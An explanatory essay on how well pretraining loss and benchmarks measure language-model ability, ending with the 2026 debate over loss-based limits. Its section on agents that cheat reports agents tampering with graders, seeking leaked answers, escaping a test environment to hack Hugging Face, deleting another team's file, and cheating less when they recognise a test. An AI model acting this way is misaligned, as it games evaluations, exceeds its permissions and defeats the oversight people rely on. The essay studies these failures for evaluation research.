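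The numerical questions also required long answers, which give a damaged model more chances to go wrong. The worst pruned version reached the limit of 2,048 tokens on about 45% of questions, often because it was repeating itself or had gone off track. The original models usually reached it on fewer than 4%. When Ye and colleagues replaced the WikiText sample with examples of financial tasks, SparseGPT regained 8.6 of the 18.3 points it had lost on numerical questions. Another general sample, from the web, brought no consistent improvement.

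Accuracy can hide damage from compression too. Dutta and others pointed out in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that a compressed model can keep the same score while many of its answers change. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If compression makes it get 60 of those wrong and 60 others right, its accuracy is still 70%, but 120 of its answers have changed. Someone who has already checked how the original model behaves would need to compare the two models' answers question by question.

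### Replacing words in the training data

Loss can stop tracking task performance even when a developer only replaces some of the words in the training data. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, continued training Llama 3 8B on news, scientific abstracts, YouTube comments or a combination of them. They added copies of sentences with some words replaced by synonyms or broader terms, such as changing "The tired coach ran home" to "The tired coach hurried home". For comparison, they trained other models on the same sentences repeated without changes. They then fine-tuned every model on seven classification tasks.

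Models whose perplexity improved more relative to their controls tended to improve more in accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.38 when a language model chose the replacements and 0.30 when they came from a dictionary, and the latter was not statistically significant. Even at 0.38, perplexity explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy gains.

A model's loss depends on how much probability it gives to the exact word in the text. A model that learns to accept "hurried" in place of "ran" may give "ran" less probability, even if it understands the sentence just as well. When Iyer and Shani replaced verbs in scientific abstracts, perplexity got worse on average, but accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points when the replacements were broader terms and 2.2 points when they were synonyms.

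However, almost all of the 4.5-point gain came from one task, GLUE, where accuracy rose by 30.9 points. Such erratic scores would weaken the correlation with any measure, so perplexity may be a better guide than it appears here.

### When is a loss comparison safe?

The evidence supports choosing between two models by loss if they meet four conditions:

- They trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, and the developer measures their loss on the same text.
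- They use the same kinds of layers to combine information across tokens, and have similar shapes.
- They had similar training, including a similar number of tokens per parameter.
- The developer measures their loss in the form in which people will use them, after any compression or fine-tuning.

A small difference in loss may not show which model will do better on downstream tasks. Tay and colleagues acknowledge in *Scale Efficiently* that a very large model will almost always beat a tiny one, but developers usually choose between models of similar size, where ranking by loss is less reliable. In that study, a model could have a loss 0.145 higher than another and still do slightly better after fine-tuning. When architectures differ greatly, no difference in loss is clearly large enough to predict which model will do better, as a tiny Transformer's results against the MLP-Mixer show.

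Loss can still help developers compare architectures if they separate it by type of token. Li and Merrill did this for a Transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model, each with about a billion parameters. Loss on repeated text revealed the recurrent model's weakness at copying, while loss on other tokens showed where the hybrid was ahead. Separating the loss takes little extra computation, because the usual calculation already produces a value for every token. Ye and colleagues recommend comparing a compressed model with the original on representative examples of the intended work and reporting the results separately for each kind of task.

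## How reliable is downstream evaluation itself?

A model's score on a task depends on its ability, but also on whether it saw the questions in training, how the tester asked them and how the answers were graded.

### Leaked questions and familiar formats

Most benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in the text developers collect for pretraining. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, and has memorized the answers to a random fifth of the test. Its score rises from 60% to 68%, because it gets all of the memorized fifth right and 60% of the rest.

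Developers can search their training data for exact copies of test questions, but this misses other ways that test material can leak into training. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures cheating by planting shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists paraphrased questions, near-duplicates of test questions, and datasets derived from the benchmark. Information can also leak through the scores alone. If a developer tries 50 versions of a model on the same test and keeps the best, part of that version's lead is luck that won't carry over to new questions.

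A direct check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) report that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They consider contamination the likely reason, though they still judge GSM8K generally valid. The check works only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

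New test questions don't remove the effect of practice with a test's format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call such practice "training on the test task" and distinguish it from leakage. A developer who knows that customers look at MMLU scores can add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. This breaks no rule, and the model may learn something useful from them. But its score is hard to compare with that of a model trained on few multiple-choice questions.

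The three researchers argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because it was trained more on the test task. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task-related examples before testing it. This requires access to the models' weights, and the results apply to the fine-tuned models rather than the ones people can use. The researchers also found that apparent jumps in ability gradually disappeared as models trained on the test task, so differences in such training may account for some of the "emergent" abilities in dispute since 2022.

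### Running out of hard tasks

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models answer nearly everything correctly. If two models score 97% and 98% on 500 questions, they differ by five questions, and a few mistakes in the answer key could explain the difference.

METR has had this problem with its time horizon measure. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people two hours. If a model completes almost every task in the suite, METR has little evidence about where the model's success rate drops to 50%. METR (2026) reported in January that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

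METR's update of November 20 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these are far from saturated, but experts have to grade the evaluations that models design, and that grading is slow and partly a matter of opinion.

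The shortage of hard tasks also limits what testers can conclude about a new model. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based that judgment mainly on a single task, a version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

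### Prompts, tools and chance

The wording of a test can affect scores as much as the choice of model. Held and colleagues got much higher MMLU scores when models chose a letter than when they had to continue with the full answer. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required at least some answers in a structured format, such as computer-readable lists, so a model could know the answer but fail because of the format. Access to tools also affects scores. The model in the original GSM8K paper had a calculator, and testing a model without one also measures its arithmetic.

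Even with a fixed prompt and fixed tools, part of any difference is chance. If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points, so a two-point gap between models could easily come from the choice of questions. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

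Scores also fluctuate during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) of models with a billion parameters. A developer who compares two models at their final checkpoints could therefore pick the wrong one by chance.

Heineman and colleagues wanted to know which benchmarks a developer can trust when using small models to choose training data for a large one. For each benchmark, they calculated two quantities:

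signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar amounts of computation

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last few checkpoints of one model

Suppose the mean score is 40%, the best and worst models are 6 points apart, and the standard deviation between checkpoints is 0.5 points. Dividing the gap and the standard deviation by the mean gives a signal of 0.15 and noise of 0.0125, a ratio of 12. If the models were only 2 points apart, the ratio would be 4, and chance would have more influence on their ranking.

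To test the signal-to-noise ratio, they used models trained on 25 different datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better scores in models with 60 million to 750 million parameters also did so in models with a billion. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated with how often the rankings agreed, but their ratio explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks. For example, HellaSwag scores were steady but close together, and ARC-Challenge scores were far apart but erratic.

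Averaging over several checkpoints and leaving out the noisiest parts of a benchmark each made the comparisons more reliable. Some subsets with fewer than half the questions worked better than the full test. However, a test that omits whole topics because their scores are noisy may no longer cover the ability it is supposed to measure.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability a test is supposed to measure. A test can be precise and still lack construct validity. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

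METR measured a much larger gap on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check agents' repairs of real bugs in public software projects. According to METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs by recent agents that passed the tests. If that applied to an agent that scored 70%, maintainers would accept only about 35% of its repairs. METR suggests that agents might be more useful with better prompting or human feedback.

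Benchmarks often have problems with construct validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid.

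Some of these figures depend on the reviewers' judgment. When two reviewers examined the same papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

### Agents that cheat or recognize a test

An agent can act on the computer where it is being tested, so it may be able to make the grader pass a task the agent hasn't done. If it completes half of its tasks and does this on a fifth of the others, it scores 60% instead of 50%. An agent may also find the answers, a problem that the US standards agency NIST calls solution contamination. NIST gives SWE-bench Verified as an example. Maintainers have already fixed the bugs in that benchmark, so an agent with internet access might find the fixes online.

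In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup in December 2026, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes its design. There are 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. These are some of the results:

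| Model | Share of runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

These rates don't show how much cheating inflates scores on other benchmarks, which may offer fewer opportunities to cheat or have better graders. But the rates differ so much that a benchmark without a check for cheating could favor one developer's models over another's.

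Checks for cheating are imperfect. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models took forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that when asked afterward, they described this as wrong less than half the time. The institute used a language model to search the records of the agents' reasoning and actions for cheating. Because this monitor can miss cases, the institute treats the resulting figures as lower bounds.

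A model may also behave differently if it realizes it is being tested. For "Measuring alignment eval tells", a November 2026 note, Girit, Hariharan and Shor of METR had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognizes a trap could behave well there and badly elsewhere, although telling two kinds of test apart is not the same as telling a test from real work.

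A small experiment suggests that this already affects results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

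peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one environment. On a larger benchmark of such traps, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although Gray Swan reports the same rate for both. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task whose grading had an accidental flaw. Its low rate on deliberate traps may therefore say little about its behavior elsewhere.

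One response is to observe models outside fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and deployment, and auditing them by trying to provoke bad behavior. Monitoring in deployment avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it can reveal a problem only once people are using the model.

### How a capability index combines benchmarks

No single benchmark covers the whole range from weak models to strong ones, so some researchers combine many into a capability index. The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

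score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal. α_b determines how steeply scores rise with capability. Building the index takes three steps:

1. Epoch collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks and puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. The models don't all have to take the same tests.
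2. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce the scores.
3. Epoch chooses the units. Adding the same number to every C and D would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch therefore has to fix two points on the scale. These appear to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which have no uncertainty intervals.

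Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 2, and α is 1 for both. Model A scores 80% on the easy one, so its capability is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Model B was tested only on the hard one and scores 50%, so its capability is 2. The index ranks B above A even though they have no test in common, because the scores of other models tested on both benchmarks show how much harder the second one is.

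Small differences in ECI mean little. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, but their 90% intervals are 159.3 to 165.8 and 159.0 to 164.9. The highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so each interval is as wide as five or six months of progress.

Larger differences are hard to interpret because the units depend on modeling choices. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than 130. The size of a one-point step also depends on the assumed curve. With the formula above, a rise from 50% to 80% on a benchmark equals 1.39 units when α is 1, and a rise from 80% to 95% equals 1.56. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores equally well but give different values.

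The formula also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. If newer benchmarks have a differently shaped curve, progress could seem to speed up or slow down when only the tests have changed. The order of the models depends much less on these assumptions, so ECI is better for ranking models than for measuring how fast they are improving.

Time horizons have more intuitive units, but equal ratios of time don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

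The times humans take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for this uncertainty changed the doubling time of the horizons by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less reliable. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

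### What better tests cost

Testers can avoid most leakage by writing new questions after the models have finished training. But they have to keep writing new ones, and they can compare scores on the old and new versions of a test only by running some of the same models on both. Programs can generate new questions easily, but mainly for problems with a regular structure.

Private questions stay useful longer, which is why Gray Swan doesn't publish its own. But outsiders can't check them for errors or judge whether they measure what the tester says they do. The questions also aren't fully private if a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send them there.

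Smoother scores, such as loss on the correct answer, can reduce noise without adding questions to the benchmark. Heineman and colleagues found that perplexity was often more reliable than accuracy for comparing models during development. But these scores require token probabilities, which companies often don't provide, and a reference answer, which many agent tasks don't have.

Reducing uncertainty is harder than reporting it. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, and a single agent task can run for hours. METR already lacks the capacity to test every model promptly, and it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases entirely.

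### Which of these faults does loss avoid?

Loss on fresh, private text avoids several of these faults. The tester doesn't have to choose an answer format or tools, and there is no grader to exploit. Loss does not saturate the way accuracy does, although it cannot fall below the entropy of the text. It is also less noisy, because every token contributes a continuous value. A million tokens of text will usually give a steadier result than 500 answers marked right or wrong.

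Leakage is still possible because new text can contain old material. A company's private code, for example, may include functions its programmers copied from public projects. Developers can also lower the loss by training on more text of the same kind, just as they can raise a multiple-choice score by training on similar questions. The tester also has to choose how much context to provide, which affects the result.

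The main weakness of loss is construct validity. To pass a SWE-bench Verified task, an agent has to repair something in a project's code, though the repair may not be good enough to use. A model can get a low loss on the same code by predicting routine lines well, even if it can't fix the bug.

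## Does pretraining loss still track ability after reinforcement learning?

In 2022, Ouyang and others at OpenAI showed how much post-training can change a base model. They post-trained several sizes of GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the results InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked the models' responses to about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a response. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scored highly.

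People preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 would have had the lower loss on web text, because loss in the GPT-3 family fell steadily with size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time.

GPT-3 often continued the text of a request instead of answering it, and InstructGPT mostly corrected that. The small InstructGPT model didn't necessarily have more knowledge than the large GPT-3. Post-training even lowered scores slightly on some standard benchmarks, until the researchers mixed in more training on ordinary text. In 2022, then, it was reasonable to think that post-training gave people access to abilities that pretraining had already produced.

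Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since become a much larger part of training. Reasoning models, which are trained this way, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and solve problems that earlier models couldn't. Pretraining loss might still be a good measure of a base model's potential, meaning what developers could get from it with suitable post-training, but a poor measure of what the finished system can do. Most of the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 comes from the gap between potential and finished ability.

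### OpenAI's loss record

When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on November 22, 2026, he argued that the techniques in modern AI mostly use the intelligence that comes from a simpler process, pretraining. On this view, progress in pretraining explains much of the progress in AI. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

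overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, all measured on held-out text from OpenAI's codebase:

| Model or range | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

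In *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, Aubard (2026) gives the same first three values and notes that the post did not name the model at 0.76.

The differences in loss look small because they are averages per token. The later model, at 0.76, has a loss 0.15 nats lower than GPT-4's. Over a typical 100 tokens that adds up to 15 nats, so the later model assigns the actual code about e^15, or 3 million, times the probability that GPT-4 does.

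Pachocki also pointed out that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers a mathematics problem, but that doesn't help the base model predict the next token of a file. Loss is therefore a stable measure of pretraining, since it doesn't depend on how long a tester lets the model reason, but it leaves out one of the main ways models have improved.

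The table may make the link between loss values and abilities look stronger than it is. The model at 0.76 presumably produced its mathematics after post-training, including whatever reinforcement learning OpenAI was using by then, so we can't tell from its results how much the lower loss contributed. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 extrapolates from a few earlier values. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports a remark by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart.

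Pachocki proposed that developers use loss to slow down when necessary. In Anthropic's summary of the proposal, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a certain milestone.

### Did pretraining speed up in 2026?

On November 24, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record, joined at a break in February 2026. If t is the date in years, t₀ is the date of the break and c is the loss at the break, their fit is

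loss = c − 0.022 × (t − t₀), before the break

loss = c − 0.156 × (t − t₀), after the break

The later slope is 7.1 times as steep as the earlier one, even though the fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model. A fall of 0.1 nats would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

The size of that ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio is sensitive because its denominator is so small. If the earlier slope were 0.016 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be about ten, even though the drop in loss over four years would be only 0.024 nats smaller. The later slope is also based on less than a year of models.

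The early decline in loss, which the fit describes as a single slow decline before a fast one, was also uneven. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, but Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, had hardly improved on GPT-4. The exception in between was GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss because it was a larger model. Loss began to fall steadily only with GPT-5.3, and it then fell steeply.

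Critics have raised four objections to reading this as a real acceleration.

The first concerns the tokenizer. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the newer o200k for GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it tends to split text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If it produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 per token would equal 0.859 per old token, and the fall since GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. An uncorrected change would hide some early progress and make the later acceleration look larger than it was. It would not explain why the loss fell so fast in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

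The philosopher Toby Ord also pointed out that the test text is code and that developers now train models on more code than they used to. A model could get better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published on November 30, compared losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three losses correlated strongly across the open-weight models in the study, and choosing one over another made little difference to the results. This weakens Ord's objection, though OpenAI may have changed its training data in ways that the developers of open-weight models did not.

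The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact. A small sample makes each measured loss less certain, but every model predicted the same text, so an unusually easy file would lower all their losses and largely cancel out of the comparison. The sample would have to favor the newer models to produce the steep fall in 2026, for example because it resembled code in their training data.

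The last objection concerns what the rapid fall in loss implies about the future. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI was releasing a backlog of delayed progress. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements that they couldn't yet use in a large model. Once OpenAI solved its problems, it could apply these improvements and use the additional computing power it had built up in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit.

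gw does not claim that this is certainly right, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. It has very different implications from the idea that AI is now speeding up its own development, because a backlog can be cleared only once. Using METR's slopes, the loss fell by about 0.09 in the four years before the break and 0.12 in the nine months after it. That averages out at 0.043 a year, only twice the earlier rate. If gw is right, this average may be a better guide to the coming years than the slope for 2026.

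Anthropic's loss record offers a partial check, since Anthropic did not necessarily have the same delays. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the record, which runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. In an update to its analysis, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR partly explains this by noting that OpenAI's loss had been relatively flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. That fits the backlog account fairly well, but a modest acceleration at Anthropic would still need another explanation.

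The two companies measured loss on different text, so only the slopes of their curves can be compared. Even this comparison is imprecise, because the same improvement can reduce loss more on one text than on another.

### Equal loss, different abilities

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 study that made loss a standard tool for planning large models. He still calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as the basis for a limit, mainly because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

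His evidence is a comparison of loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The last column adds scores on Epoch AI's public index, taken from its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The GPT-4o score is for the original May 2024 version.

| Model | Loss (nats per token) | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
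| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. Ivanov cites Epoch's estimate that the best ECI score rises by 16.6 points a year, and at that rate the gap equals about 16 months of progress. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. The public index gives nearly the same results, with uncertainty intervals of 131.4 to 139.3 for GPT-4.5 and 143.9 to 148.9 for o3, so chance in the choice of benchmarks is unlikely to explain o3's higher score.

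Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Over a longer period, scores on the public index rose more, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 152.0 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, with little change in loss.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The scores don't show how much of the gain comes from that training and how much from the extra computation that reasoning models use to answer each question, because the training makes the extra computation useful. The finished systems differ greatly in ability despite having similar pretraining losses, so the base model's loss is inadequate for choosing between finished models.

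The same table gives some support for using loss as a measure of potential. OpenAI trained neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 to reason at length before answering, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher on Anthropic's index and 9 points higher on the public one. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's unreleased November model also had a much lower loss than earlier models and a capability score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Raschka is struck by how well loss still correlates with how capable models seem in practice.

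A direct way to test potential would be to apply the same reinforcement learning to base models with different losses and compare the results. The companies have not published such a test. Their released models usually differ in both pretraining and post-training, so researchers have to separate their effects statistically.

### How much can models improve at the same loss?

Ivanov tried this with open-weight reasoning models whose base models outsiders can download and test. The sample included every such model with an ECI score except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the computer. The 19 models in the sample have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters and were released from January 2025 to July 2026.

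For each one, Ivanov measured the base model's loss on text that had appeared after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted it for differences between tokenizers. The next step was to fit a linear formula of this form:

ECI = a − b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date in years)

The constant b is how many points the score rises for each unit the loss falls, at a given date. The constant c is how many points the score rises per year, at a given loss. It was estimated at 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two base models have the same loss but their finished versions came out a year apart, the formula therefore predicts that the later one will score about 7 points higher.

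The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90), a close fit given how much these models differ in size and developer. But the formula uses both loss and release date, so this doesn't show that loss alone would predict the scores that well. Some of the fit may also be luck, because the formula's three constants were fitted to only 19 models.

Ivanov compared the 6.9 points a year that remained after accounting for loss with progress at the open-weight frontier, meaning the best score achieved by any open-weight model so far. In the period of reasoning models, the frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so the remaining gain was 52% of the frontier's pace, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

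If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years, models held at the same loss would gain about 14 points instead of 27, so they would end up where they would otherwise have been after one year. Ivanov notes that this could still be worthwhile and might even be the right amount to slow down.

The estimate may not apply under such a limit. In the period Ivanov studied, developers could improve both pretraining and post-training. If a limit prevented them from improving pretraining, they would probably put more money and staff into post-training, and scores at a fixed loss might rise faster than before. Halving is therefore the most one could expect. But progress might instead be slower, because developers of open-weight models often train them on the outputs of stronger closed models, and they would lose that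 source of improvement if the limit also held back closed models.

The release date is also an imperfect stand-in for post-training because it reflects everything that changed over those 18 months, such as better software for running agents or pretraining data chosen to prepare models for later reinforcement learning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the training data changes the relationship between loss and task performance, so two of Ivanov's base models could have equal losses but different potential.

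### Why did loss change pace when the indexes did not?

Ivanov's formula describes a gradual trend, but OpenAI's loss and the capability indexes changed pace at different times. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In early 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, the MCI, changed pace.

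The change in 2024 is easier to explain, because reinforcement learning improved the finished models in ways that loss did not reflect. The lack of a change in 2026 is more puzzling. If loss measures a base model's potential, better base models should give better finished models.

In a research note that Techkoll summarizes, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR proposed on December 5 an explanation: a model's benchmark results depend on how good its base model is and how effectively it uses additional output tokens. A model that uses them well can try several approaches to a problem, check its work and correct mistakes. The indexes let models write as much as they need, so progress in either area raises scores, while loss reflects only the quality of the base model. According to the note, the balance between the two factors has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

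An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the observed pattern. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, 2 of those points come from better base models and 12 from better use of output tokens. In 2026, 8 come from better base models and 6 from better use of output tokens. The loss falls much faster in the second year, but the index rises at the same rate.

The weakness of this explanation is that gains from output tokens must have slowed just as gains from pretraining increased, so that the two changes offset each other. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from one to the other, but the note offers this only as a possibility, and METR says its notes are less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

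Other possible explanations are simpler. The loss may have improved more on code than on the abilities that the indexes measure. The indexes may also be too imprecise to reveal a change of pace within a few months, since a single ECI score can be uncertain by 3 points in either direction. And the size of an index point depends on how researchers fit the index, so a larger real improvement at the top of the scale may not add more points.

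It may also be misleading to combine companies in one trend. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist divided the ECI record by developer. The change in 2024 was mostly due to OpenAI, whose scores began to rise about twice as fast and soon set the overall record. Anthropic's rate of improvement showed a similar doubling only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether this later change was also an effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than a sign that AI agents were speeding up research. If so, a change of pace in the overall index partly reflects which company is in the lead, so there is less reason to expect it to match a change in OpenAI's loss.

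### Should developers agree on loss limits?

A limit on loss has a clear advantage over the main alternative, a limit on computation, because it applies however efficiently a developer reached that loss. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally in a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, considers loss a much better basis because much of the recent speedup comes from using computation more efficiently. Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time, so a limit at that level would not have stopped them.

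Loss also gives an earlier warning than an index score, because developers can measure it during pretraining, whereas they can compute an index score only after reinforcement learning has turned the model into an agent.

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) includes Kaplan's objection that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, as the scores for o1 and o3 show. For example, a limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

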